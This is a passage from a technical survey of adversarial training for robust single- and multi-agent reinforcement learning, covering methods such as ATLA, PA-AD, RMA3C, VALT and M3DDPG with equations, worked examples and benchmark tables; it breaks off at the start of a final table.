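Most gradient attacks used in training aim to change an agent's next action, but the harm from a false reading often comes later. A reading that turns a robot towards the wrong landmark may cause a collision ten steps later. A learned adversary can discover such delayed effects because it learns from the returns of whole episodes.

### The worst adversary for a fixed policy

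Suppose the three robots have finished training and their policies no longer change. To the adversary, the robots are then just part of the environment. Its action is the false state $\tilde{s}$ that it shows them. They respond with a joint action $a$, the environment moves from the true state $s$ to $s'$, and the adversary receives the negative of the team's reward. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for a single agent, this is an ordinary Markov decision process. Its transition probabilities and rewards are

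$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, \tilde{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a), \qquad \hat{r}(s, \tilde{s}) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s})\, r(s, a).$$

A false state outside the allowed set $B(s)$ earns the adversary a large penalty, so the best adversary never uses one. The agent's worst-case value then satisfies

$$\bar{V}(s) = \min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, \bar{V}(s') \Big].$$

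Each application of the right-hand side multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, whatever the initial guess. The worst-case adversary can be deterministic, because in each true state one false state attains the minimum.

For example, a robot that earns 1 at every step has a return of 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. One false reading halves its reward for that step. Another leaves the current reward intact but sends the robot into a dead end, where it earns nothing more. An adversary that minimizes only the next reward repeats the first reading, which reduces the return to $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$. In the equation, $\bar{V}$ is the smaller of $0.5 + 0.9\bar{V}$ and 1. The only solution is $\bar{V} = 1$, so the worst adversary uses the second reading at once.

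Han and colleagues extended the result to teams that share one reward. The adversaries then have the same objective, so they can act as a single adversary that chooses a false state for every agent. If each agent has its own reward, the adversaries' objectives can conflict, and a single worst adversary may not exist.

Realistic tasks have too many states for an exact solution. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore used PPO to train a neural network as the adversary. The network takes the true state as input and outputs a shift, which the algorithm clips to the budget. The attacker has to run episodes with the victim and observe the rewards, but doesn't need the victim's gradients. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, an ordinary PPO policy scored 5,687 without an attack and 268 under the strongest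 earlier attack. The learned adversary lowered the score to −872 by making the robot run backwards.

A learned adversary can also expose weaknesses that don't come from neural networks. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent in a small grid world a lookup table instead of a network. The adversary could only report a cell next to the agent's true position, yet it repeatedly steered the agent into traps. A smoothness penalty on a network can't fix such a policy, but a controller with eight memory states, computed for that particular adversary, earned close to the full reward.

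### ATLA: training in turns

The worst adversary for one policy is usually not the worst for the next, so the adversary has to keep learning while the agent does. ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), from the same 2021 paper, repeats two phases:

1. Freeze the adversary and run the agent on perturbed observations. Store what the agent perceived, what it did and what it earned, and update the agent.
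2. Freeze the agent and run new episodes. Store the true states, the adversary's shifts and the negated rewards, and update the adversary.

Both updates maximize the PPO objective

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(w_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(w_t, 1-c, 1+c)\, A_t\big)\right].$$

Here $w_t$ is the probability of the chosen action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $A_t$ measures how much better than expected the action turned out. The clipping removes any gain from moving $w_t$ more than $c$ away from 1. In the second phase, the shift takes the place of the action, and $A_t$ comes from the negated rewards.

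PPO learns only from episodes that the current networks produced, so each phase needs new episodes. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) report in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* that this increases training from 5 million to 10 million environment steps on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and from 10 million to 20 million on Ant.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested the finished agents strictly. They trained 21 agents per method, attacked each with six kinds of attack, including new adversaries trained against that agent, and reported the agent with median robustness. Its lowest returns were as follows:

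| Lowest return under attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| State-adversarial PPO | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| ATLA without memory | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

The paper says ATLA without memory beats state-adversarial PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but in its reported results, ATLA without memory has a lower mean score in all four tasks. Memory helps, as the theory of fixed adversaries predicts, but it isn't enough on its own. PPO with memory but no adversary in training scored −886 on HalfCheetah and −513 on Ant.

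Without the smoothness penalty, ATLA helped little on Ant, which has 111 inputs, compared with 17 or fewer in the other tasks. Combining the two also reduced performance without an attack on HalfCheetah less than the penalty alone did. The combination scored 6,157, compared with 3,632 for state-adversarial PPO, which uses only the penalty, and 7,117 for ordinary PPO.

### PA-AD: choosing the mistake first

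On Ant, ATLA's adversary chooses 111 numbers at every step, while the robot's action has only 8. PA-AD (policy adversarial actor-director), which Nakanishi and colleagues credit to a 2022 paper by Sun and colleagues, searches the smaller action space. A network called the director picks the direction in which to push the agent's policy, such as "make robot 2 go left". A gradient solver, called the actor, then looks for a perturbation within the budget that has this effect. The director's reward is the negative of the team's, so it learns which mistakes do the most harm over an episode. Unlike ATLA's adversary, the solver needs access to the victim's network, which a designer has during training.

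Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks*, built a version for teams in which a second QMIX team is the director. If agent $i$ prefers action $u^i$ and the director wants $\hat{a}^i$, the solver takes one FGSM step that increases

$$-L_1(\tilde{o}^i, \hat{a}^i) + L_2(\tilde{o}^i, u^i).$$

$L_1$ and $L_2$ are cross-entropy losses, so the step makes the director's action more likely and the preferred one less likely. The team and the director train in turns, as in ATLA. PA-AD makes the search easier but doesn't reduce the number of environment steps. Nakanishi and colleagues list the same 10 and 20 million steps for its alternating version.

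### Four ways to train a QMIX team

Guo and colleagues compared FGSM training, a penalty on changes of action, ATLA and PA-AD on four StarCraft maps. Every agent was under attack at every step, with a budget of 0.2 on three maps and 0.05 on the fourth. For ATLA, the adversary was a MAPPO team. The robust teams trained for 405,000 steps and the ordinary team for 205,000. Averaged over the four maps, the win rates were:

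| Training | No attack | FGSM | ATLA attack | PA-AD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 99.5% | 1.3% | 61.3% | 0.5% |
| FGSM | 94.8% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 85.0% |
| Penalty | 83.0% | 96.5% | 97.5% | 84.0% |
| ATLA | 85.8% | 0.8% | 75.5% | 3.8% |
| PA-AD | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 95.5% |

Training with PA-AD gave the most consistent results, with teams winning at least 90% of games on every map under every attack. The other methods had some failures that don't show up in the averages. Without an attack, for example, the team with the penalty won only 34% of its games on the map with three marines a side. FGSM training did well for such a simple method, even against PA-AD.

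The results for ATLA reflect the difficulty of training its adversary more than the value of training against a strong one. Ordinary QMIX won 61.3% of games under the ATLA attack but only 1.3% under FGSM, so the supposedly optimal adversary did far less harm than a single gradient step. Guo and colleagues ran into exploding gradients and used a learning rate of one millionth for the adversary, 700 times lower than the rate Han and colleagues used for their MAPPO agents. An adversary that learns this slowly may never become effective. ATLA also has to produce a perturbation for every agent at once, which makes its search harder.

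Each result comes from one trained team per map. The paper describes 32 games per test, but a win rate of 0.98 is impossible in 32 games. All the published rates are possible with 62 games. If each test used 62 games, a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

### RMA3C: updating both sides at once

RMA3C (robust multi-agent adversarial actor-critic), the method that Han and colleagues designed for their max-min objective, has no separate phases. Each agent has an actor and an adversary, and a centralized critic $Q(s,a)$ sees the true state. At every step, the adversaries read that state and output shifts, the algorithm projects the results into the allowed ball, and the agents act on what they perceive. A buffer stores the true state, the joint action, the reward and the next state. The algorithm then updates the critic and applies gradient descent-ascent to the policies:

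$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta J(\theta, \omega), \qquad \omega \leftarrow \omega - \eta_\omega \nabla_\omega J(\theta, \omega).$$

$J$ is the critic's estimate of the team's expected return, $\theta$ is the agents' parameters, and $\omega$ is the adversaries' parameters. Both gradients use the old parameters, so neither side's update depends on the other's latest update.

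Both sides learn from the same episodes and the same critic, so RMA3C needs no second set of environment steps. The paper lists 10,000 training episodes of 25 steps (250,000 steps) in its settings but mentions 100,000 episodes in its main text, which would be 2.5 million steps.

The agents' learning rate was 0.01 and the adversaries' was 0.001. This is surprising because an adversary would normally need to learn faster than the agents to stay close to the inner minimum of the max-min problem. The adversaries' lower rate probably made training more stable, but they may have lagged behind the worst case.

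### What Han and colleagues measured

The random noise in the 2022 experiments came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread parameter 0.5, cut off at −1 and 1. These limits match the adversary's $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1.0. Han and colleagues averaged the test rewards over 2,000 episodes and 10 runs. The table shows MADDPG and RMA3C in all four tasks, including exchange target, in which each of two agents knows only the other's goal.

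| Mean reward | MADDPG, clean | MADDPG, random noise | MADDPG, trained adversary | RMA3C, random noise | RMA3C, trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | −388.6 | −487.7 | −537.6 | −390.2 | −400.8 |
| Exchange target | −45.8 | −55.8 | −71.7 | −46.2 | −50.2 |
| Keep away | −8.8 | −11.2 | −14.7 | −9.0 | −9.6 |
| Physical deception | 3.0 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

In cooperative navigation, random noise lowers MADDPG's reward by 99 points and the trained adversary lowers it by 149, so the drop from noise is about two thirds as large. In the other three tasks, it is between 39% and 45% as large. An adversary can shift every input by the full budget of 1.0, while the noise typically shifts an input by 0.44 or 0.50, depending on whether the spread parameter is a standard deviation or a variance.

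The MADDPG teams in the noise and adversary columns had also trained with the disturbance in their column. A team that trains against a fixed adversary can specialize in it, so in principle MADDPG should do at least as well against that adversary as RMA3C, which trained against a changing one. Yet MADDPG scored 137 points less in cooperative navigation, a gap that the max-min objective can't easily explain. RMA3C may have been optimized more, since the settings list 20 gradient steps for it, or its critic may have had an advantage from access to the true state.

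The test adversary came from RMA3C's own training run, so RMA3C had already trained against it. MADDPG might do worse against an adversary trained to attack it specifically. The experiment also doesn't include a score for RMA3C with clean observations, so it doesn't show how much training for robustness reduced RMA3C's performance when there is no attack.

RMA3C's headline improvements of 46.56% under random noise and 54.02% under the trained adversary are both measured against MAPPO in the exchange target task. Against MADDPG in the same task, the gains are 17% and 30%. With six agents in cooperative navigation, RMA3C scored −3,079 under the trained adversary, only 1.4% better than MAPPO's −3,122, compared with a 30% advantage with three agents. Han and colleagues report a gain of up to 9.57% with six agents, which is the margin over MADDPG. The margin over M3DDPG, which scored slightly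 worse than MADDPG, is 10.8%.

### An adversary that varies its attacks

A deterministic adversary is enough to find the worst case for a fully trained policy, but a policy still in training can learn to undo one particular shift in its observations. Zhou et al. (2025) argue that existing methods often overfit to their training perturbations in this way, and propose a stochastic adversary.

Their method, ATSA (adversarial training with stochastic adversary), has two parts, like PA-AD. A stochastic director chooses how to change the agents' policies, and a generator produces false observations that should cause that change. A separate loss measures the gap between the change the director asked for and the change the false observations caused. The adversary trains alongside the team, and the director minimizes

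$$\mathbb{E}[\text{team return}] - \alpha\,\mathcal{H},$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the director's policy and $\alpha$ sets how much variety is worth. In a problem with a single step, the best director chooses mistake $\hat{a}$ with a probability proportional to $e^{-Q(\hat{a})/\alpha}$. Suppose making robot 2 go left leaves the team with a return of 2, going right leaves 3 and staying put leaves 10. With $\alpha = 1$, the director chooses left 73% of the time, right 27% and staying put almost never. The robot therefore practises against both serious mistakes, whereas an adversary without the entropy term would always choose left.

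Zhou et al. proved that the director's policy converges to a global optimum, but because the objective includes entropy, that optimum does not quite minimize the team's return. In the example, the team averages 2.27 under the random director and 2 under the deterministic one. The entropy term is therefore useful in training but should be left out when testing the final policy. In StarCraft and simulated driving, ATSA outperformed the earlier methods in its comparison.

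### Learning without a second set of episodes

For single agents, Nakanishi and colleagues removed the adversary's own reinforcement learning entirely. When the adversary shows $\tilde{s}$ in the true state $s$, its expected return is just the agent's with the sign reversed:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s, \tilde{s}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})}\left[Q(s, a)\right].$$

The agent's critic therefore already contains what the adversary needs to know, provided that it estimates returns under continued attack. Their method, VALT (virtual alternative training), builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, which means that it can learn from stored steps that older policies produced. The two versions differ in how they find the adversary:

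- VALT-SOFT trains a network to choose false observations at random, with harmful ones more likely. The probabilities follow the same exponential rule as in the example with robot 2.
- VALT-EPS mixes uniform noise with the single most harmful observation that a few gradient steps can find.

In each update, the algorithm trains the critic on the value under the current adversary, then improves the agent while holding that adversary fixed. For comparison, Nakanishi and colleagues also combined SAC with a separate PPO adversary, which needed 5 million extra steps on HalfCheetah and 10 million on Ant. All methods in the table also use a smoothness penalty. The lowest return is the worst result over a set of attacks that includes trained adversaries.

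| | HalfCheetah: steps | Clean | Lowest | Ant: steps | Clean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with penalty | 5M | 5,613 | 2,839 | 10M | 5,543 | 3,196 |
| ATLA | 10M | 5,082 | 3,504 | 20M | 5,433 | 2,408 |
| ATLA with PA-AD | 10M | 5,137 | 3,235 | 20M | 5,350 | 2,700 |
| SAC with penalty | 1M | 6,350 | 2,026 | 3M | 6,790 | 68 |
| SAC with PPO adversary | 6M | 7,487 | 1,823 | 13M | 6,351 | −354 |
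| VALT-EPS | 1M | 6,027 | 4,647 | 3M | 6,332 | 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 1M | 5,881 | 3,584 | 3M | 6,719 | 2,757 |

On HalfCheetah, both versions of VALT beat ATLA with a tenth of its environment steps. On Ant, PPO with only the penalty had the highest worst-case score, though it needed more than three times as many steps as VALT. The VALT and PPO agents also faced slightly different attacks. A gradient attack on the agent's own action values produced the lowest score for VALT-EPS in both tasks and for VALT-SOFT on Ant. PPO has no action values, so the PPO agents faced a different gradient attack.

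Environment steps account for only part of the training time. The gradient search in VALT-EPS takes so much computation that Nakanishi and colleagues used uniform noise instead when they collected episodes. In a fast simulator, extra episodes may take less time than extra gradient steps, while on real robots collecting episodes is usually the bottleneck.

### How joint training goes wrong

The return during training depends on both networks, so a rise can mean that the team has improved or that its adversary has become weaker. A designer can tell these apart by regularly testing the team on clean observations and against the current adversary, a few saved earlier adversaries and a simple gradient attack with the same budget.

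**Cycling.** Each side may keep reacting to the other without either getting better. As a minimal example, let the agent control $x$, the adversary control $y$, and the return be $xy$. The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$. Gradient descent-ascent with a step size of 0.1 gives

$$x \leftarrow x + 0.1y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - 0.1x.$$

The pair circles the equilibrium about once every 63 steps and drifts outwards, so after 100 steps it is 1.64 times as far away as when it started. If the players take turns instead, the distance stays bounded, but they still circle. Han and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent-ascent may not converge. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that SAC with a PPO adversary performed poorly because of a similar problem, since the two learners have to stay in balance to find a sharp equilibrium.

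Cycling appears in training curves as a return that repeatedly rises and falls with no lasting trend. The team may also do well against the current adversary but badly against earlier ones. Continuing to train against earlier adversaries helps, as it did for the message filter that Xue and colleagues trained against a growing collection of attackers.

**Overfitting to the current adversary** is harder to notice, because the return under the training adversary keeps improving. The sign of it is a widening gap between that return and the return under other attacks. The ATLA-trained team of two marines, playing against one enemy, won every game under the ATLA attack, but none under FGSM or PA-AD and only 53% without an attack. A more varied adversary, such as the one in ATSA, is one remedy.

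Real attackers may also have a different goal from the training adversary. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) models a continuum of possible adversaries, each with its own objective, instead of a single adversary that minimizes the team's return.

An adversary that is too strong can keep the agents from learning. If its budget lets it show the same reading in every state, the agents can learn nothing from their observations. Even a smaller budget can overwhelm a team that has not yet learned the task. The return under attack then drops early and stays flat, and the clean return falls with it or never rises. Nakanishi and colleagues saw training on Ant break down when VALT-SOFT collected all its experience under attack, which they attribute to excessive pessimism. An even mix of clean and attacked steps generally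 worked well. Li and colleagues' method, BARPO, also relies on a weakened adversary. A designer can also start with a small budget and raise it once the team can do the task.

If the adversary never learns, the return under attack stays close to the clean return from the beginning, which is easy to mistake for robustness. Comparing the adversary with FGSM at the same budget usually reveals the problem. If FGSM's single gradient step does more damage, as it did to ordinary QMIX, the adversary needs more training, a higher learning rate or a smaller search space before the team's results against it are good evidence of robustness.

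## Perturbing actions, rewards and dynamics

In an action perturbation, such as the jammed wheel, the robot observes the true state $s$ and chooses $a$, but the environment executes a different action $\hat{a}$, so the next state is drawn from $p(s' \mid s, \hat{a})$.

When its observations are true, the robot always knows which room it is in, so doing well in one room doesn't conflict with doing well in the other. Suppose an adversary replaces the robot's action with the wrong one in 10% of steps. Going left in room A and right in room B still earns 0.9 per step on average, for a return of 90, and no other policy does better in either room. The designer therefore no longer has to weight the rooms by their starting probabilities.

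### Replacing an action or blending it

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two models that later work still uses for comparison. In the first, the adversary's action $\bar{a}$ replaces the agent's action $a$ with probability $\alpha$. In the second, the environment always carries out a blend of the two:

$$\hat{a} = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar{a}.$$

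For example, suppose a motor command ranges from −1 (full reverse) to 1 (full ahead) and $\alpha = 0.1$. The robot chooses 0.6 and the adversary chooses −1. Under replacement, the motor receives 0.6 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, so the command has a mean of $0.9 \times 0.6 - 0.1 = 0.44$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} \times 1.6 = 0.48$. Under blending, the motor receives 0.44 at every step, so the mean is the same but the standard deviation is zero.

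Which model does more harm depends on the task. If the robot stands with its back to a staircase, replacement is dangerous because a single backward step would be disastrous, while the blend is harmless. If the robot needs a command of at least 0.5 to climb a ramp, replacement interrupts one step in ten, while the blend stops it completely unless it issues a larger command. A command of 0.78, for example, produces 0.6 under a steady blend. The robot can't compensate in a step when the adversary's action replaces its own, so it has to stay away from the staircase in advance.

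Replacement represents intermittent takeover, such as a sudden push or a hacked radio link that occasionally delivers the attacker's command. Blending represents a constant actuator bias, such as a motor that always pulls to one side. Tessler and colleagues also compare blending to using a robot heavier or lighter than the simulated one. Blending covers more than these faults, because the adversary may choose a new $\bar{a}$ at every step.

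The two models also have different optimal policies. Under replacement, only one of the two actions takes effect in any step, so the agent's best choice doesn't depend on the adversary's action in that step. Tessler and colleagues proved that some deterministic policy is then optimal. Under blending, the agent may have to act at random. Suppose an obstacle stands straight ahead and the reward is $|\hat{a}|$, the distance by which the robot steers to either side. A robot that always steers fully right gets 0.8 at worst, because the adversary pushes left. If it steers fully left or fully right with equal probability, the adversary doesn't know which way to push, and the robot averages 0.9.

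### Training against action adversaries

Tessler and colleagues added an adversary network to DDPG, the single-agent method that MADDPG extends. They chose their settings on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and used them on other robots. In most tasks, both models beat ordinary DDPG when the robot's mass changed or random actions interrupted it, and even when nothing disturbed it. The main exception was a pole-balancing task, where training with replacement did worse than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole.

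Those were the 2019 results, and a later comparison was much less favourable. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, let the adversary add a shift $\delta$ of at most $\varepsilon$ to each number in the action. Their agent has no adversary network. Instead, it learns a second critic that assumes the most harmful shift at every future step:

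$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\, Q_{\text{adv}}(s', a'+\delta)\Big].$$

Gradient steps approximate the minimum. As in VALT, the adversary comes from the critic, but here it changes the critic's action input. The policy learns from a weighted sum of the ordinary critic and $Q_{\text{adv}}$. When their gradients conflict, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each.

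Nie and colleagues added this critic to TD3, a successor to DDPG, and called the result OA-TD3. For the strongest attack, they trained a new $Q_{\text{adv}}$ for each finished policy and applied the shift it rated worst. The row for Tessler's two models gives the higher of their scores in each test.

| Return | Ant: clean | Random noise | Strongest attack | Walker2d: clean | Random noise | Strongest attack |
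|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 5,548 | 5,447 | 719 | 3,953 | 3,925 | 740 |
| TD3 trained with random noise | 5,330 | 4,766 | 2,130 | 3,830 | 3,790 | 1,064 |
| Tessler's models | 705 | 439 | 56 | 2,616 | 2,571 | 1,070 |
| OA-TD3 | 6,228 | 5,793 | 2,853 | 4,725 | 4,713 | 1,172 |

Tessler's models lost most of their clean performance on Ant, although the 2019 paper reported gains on most tasks. The 2019 experiments compared them with DDPG, a weaker algorithm than TD3, which may explain part of the difference. Plain random noise was a strong baseline. On Walker2d under the strongest attack, OA-TD3 beat it by 108 points, less than the standard error of either result. OA-TD3's advantage on Walker2d is clearer without an attack.

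### Disturbances that last

The adversaries in these experiments can reverse direction from one step to the next, whereas real wind usually keeps blowing the same way. In *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) therefore also limited how much a perturbation may change between steps, usually to a fifth of the budget. At that limit, a perturbation takes ten steps to go from a full push left to a full push right. They argue that preparing for sudden reversals can make a policy too cautious.

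GRAD keeps a growing collection of policies for the agent and another for the adversary, and trains each new policy against a mixture of the other side's collection. The tests used adversaries trained from scratch against the finished agents. On Humanoid, GRAD beat the other methods by 17% under ordinary action attacks and by 40% under slowly changing ones.

In a test with false observations, one earlier robust method did worse when the attacker had to change its perturbation slowly. In theory, this limit can only weaken an attacker, since an unrestricted one could choose the same slow attacks. But the smaller search space apparently helped the attacker find a harmful strategy that the unrestricted one had missed. Adding such a limit is therefore an easy way to strengthen a test, even if the real disturbance could change quickly.

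### Random legal actions

Discrete actions can be replaced but not blended, because no action lies halfway between "move left" and "attack enemy 3". The simplest method replaces the agent's action with a random one with probability $\alpha$. The draw must include only legal actions, since a StarCraft unit can't attack an enemy out of range. Because the random action sometimes matches the agent's own choice, only 8% of actions change in cooperative navigation, which has five actions, when $\alpha = 0.1$. In a team of three, at least one agent's action then changes in about 22% of steps.

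The learned policy also depends on which action the training algorithm stores. If a Q-learning method such as QMIX stores the action that the robot chose, the replacements become part of the environment, and the team learns to keep its distance from danger. If it stores the action that the robot carried out, the update treats each replacement as exploration and learns the best policy for an environment without replacements, so the team would still walk along the edge of the staircase even after training with disturbances throughout.

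A harsher form of action perturbation picks the legal action that does the most harm. Lin and colleagues found in 2020 that QMIX's own value estimates do not reliably identify that action, so the adversary needs its own critic. Attacks on coordination also choose which agents to disturb and when.

### M3DDPG: preparing for the other agents' worst actions

From robot 1's point of view, robots 2 and 3 are part of the environment, so training can also disturb their actions. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, introduced M3DDPG, which trains each agent as if all the others acted to hurt it. Finding their worst joint action at every update would take too long, so the method approximates it with one gradient step. For agent $i$, an update works as follows:

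1. The agents act normally in the environment, and the algorithm stores what they observed, their actions, the rewards and the next observations $x'$.
2. Slowly changing copies of the actors choose the next actions $a'_1, \dots, a'_N$ at $x'$.
3. For every other agent $j$, the algorithm computes $g_j$, the gradient of agent $i$'s critic with respect to $a'_j$, and shifts that action in the harmful direction by $\delta_j = -\beta\, g_j / \|g_j\|$.
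4. The critic learns to predict agent $i$'s reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next step with the shifted actions.
5. The algorithm shifts the other agents' stored actions in the same way and adjusts agent $i$'s actor to do well against them.

Suppose robot 1's critic has the gradient (3, −4), of length 5, with respect to robot 2's movement. With $\beta = 0.1$, robot 2's assumed action shifts by (−0.06, 0.08), and robot 1's estimated value falls by about $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. With $\beta = 0$, the method is ordinary MADDPG. The disturbed actions are used only to compute the update, so no robot carries them out during training. Implementations should compute the gradient in step 3 at $x'$, although one of the printed formulas uses the current observations.

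In 2019, Li, Wu and colleagues tested M3DDPG in four particle games with opponents: covert communication, keep away, physical deception and predator-prey. In direct matches, M3DDPG agents facing MADDPG opponents scored highest in every game, and MADDPG agents facing M3DDPG opponents scored lowest. M3DDPG also did better than MADDPG in all four games when the researchers froze the trained agents and trained a new opponent from scratch to minimize their reward. This is a stricter test than many later studies used, but only the opponent changed, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a teammate fails.

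A single gradient step also explores only actions close to those the other agents already take. Li, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may still do badly against an opponent with a very different strategy.

### When a teammate is not an enemy

Assuming the worst about an opponent is often realistic, but a teammate rarely tries to do harm. Suppose robot 1 can help robot 2 carry a heavy box, which earns 10 points if both lift and nothing otherwise, or carry a small box alone for a guaranteed 3 points. If robot 1 assumes the worst about robot 2, it always takes the small box. But if robot 2 fails with probability $p$, choosing the heavy box earns $10(1-p)$ points on average, which exceeds 3 when $p$ is below 0.7. Always taking the small box loses 7 points each time robot 2 would have lifted the heavy one.

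M3DDPG is less pessimistic than this, because a small $\beta$ makes robot 2 lift slightly less well rather than not at all. It becomes more cautious as the team grows. If each teammate's shift lowers the estimated value by 0.5, two teammates lower it by 1 and nine lower it by 4.5, although nine robots are unlikely to all fail at once in the most harmful way. Li, Wu and colleagues expected to need perturbations only for opponents, but found that smaller perturbations for teammates also helped. A separate $\beta$ for teammates, smaller than the one for opponents, is therefore a sensible starting point.

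Training real adversarial partners causes a worse problem. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) observed that in cooperative tasks such partners learn to sabotage the task, which stops further learning. Their remedy requires every agent to be rational, meaning its policy must be a best response to some possible partner. Robot 2 may then leave robot 1 with the heavy box and fetch a small one, since that is the right choice if it expects robot 1 to do the same, but it may not block the doorway. Robot 1 therefore learns to cope with partners that follow other plans, but not with partners that attack it.

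### A player called nature

The agents may also be wrong about the game itself. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, describe this with an extra player, nature, that picks the rewards $\bar{R}^i$ and transition probabilities $\bar{P}$ from fixed sets. Each agent $i$ prepares for the choice that is worst for it:

$$V^i(s) = \max_{\pi^i} \min_{\bar{R}^i,\, \bar{P}} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big(\bar{R}^i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar{P}(s' \mid s,a)\, V^i(s')\Big).$$

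An equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions and the sets are closed and bounded. Robust equilibria can fail to exist when an adversary alters observations, but here the agents see the true state and can respond to each state separately.

The R-MADDPG algorithm adds a network for nature to MADDPG. This network outputs a reward for each situation, and the critics learn from these rewards. The agents' policies and nature's network are updated in opposite directions. The experiments perturbed only rewards, adding truncated Gaussian noise of size $\lambda$. In cooperative navigation without noise, MADDPG, M3DDPG and R-MADDPG all learned to cover the landmarks in nearly every episode. At higher noise levels, MADDPG and M3DDPG had trouble learning the task, while R-MADDPG still reached much higher success rates.

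The results for keep away were mixed. The table shows how many steps per episode the agent held its landmark against an opponent trained with MADDPG.

| Agent trained with | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 16.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| M3DDPG | 16.7 | 9.6 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| R-MADDPG | 5.1 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 5.4 |

R-MADDPG did best with noisy rewards, though its lead over M3DDPG at $\lambda = 1$ is well within the margin of error. Without noise, it lost more than two thirds of the time on the landmark. This is hard to explain as a tradeoff for robustness, because if nature's set contains only the true reward, nature cannot change the reward and R-MADDPG should behave like MADDPG. Either nature's set did not shrink with the noise, or nature's network learned the reward badly. In predator-prey, R-MADDPG did better than MADDPG at every noise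 level, including zero.

The noise was also random, although R-MADDPG is designed for the worst case. If the truncation is symmetric, the noise doesn't change the average reward, so the best policy stays the same and is only harder to learn. These 2020 experiments therefore show that R-MADDPG learns well from noisy rewards, but not whether it can withstand a reward function that is wrong in a harmful direction, such as one from a simulator that fails to register collisions.

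### Adversaries that push

An adversary can perturb the dynamics by applying physical forces. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats modelling errors as extra forces on the robot. If the simulator has too little friction, for example, the real robot moves as if an extra force were slowing it down. The paper's method, RARL, trains a second policy to apply the forces that most reduce the robot's performance. The designer can then limit just the size of the forces, without having to list every parameter that could be wrong. Unlike action perturbations, forces can also act directly on things without a motor, such as a robot's body or a landmark. Pinto and colleagues reported that robots trained this way coped better with differences between training and test conditions.

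A robot trained against one adversary may learn to resist only one style of pushing. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trained a robot against a group of adversaries and updated only the most harmful ones. Its tests included random noise on the robot's actions and a new attacker trained against each finished policy. RARL, which uses a single adversary, performed fairly well under the noise, but the group method did better against the new attacker. Updating every adversary in the group worked badly, even against the group's most harmful member.

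### How much data robust training needs

Researchers who study the theory of robust Markov games try to determine how many observed transitions a learner needs to guarantee a good worst-case result. Small errors in the dynamics can greatly change a game's outcome. In *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024) describe a game between a fisherman and the police in which one parameter is 0.049 in city A and 0.051 in city B. The equilibrium from city B leads to no punishments and the one from city A leads to a revoked licence, but the robust equilibrium is the same in both cities.

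Most of this work uses total variation to limit nature, which may move at most a share $\sigma$ of the probability from some next states to others. Replacing actions with probability $\alpha$ also moves at most a share $\alpha$ of the probability, but only to states that some action can reach. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) also describes the two kinds of uncertainty set as closely related.

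The bounds below assume a simulator that can start from any state, and they omit constants and logarithmic factors. $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the number of steps in an episode, $A_i$ the number of actions of agent $i$ and $A_*$ the largest of these. $D$ is the smaller of $H$ and $1/\sigma$ when all agents face the same $\sigma$, and $\eta$ is the largest gain any agent could still make by deviating.

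| | What nature may change | Samples |
|---|---|---|
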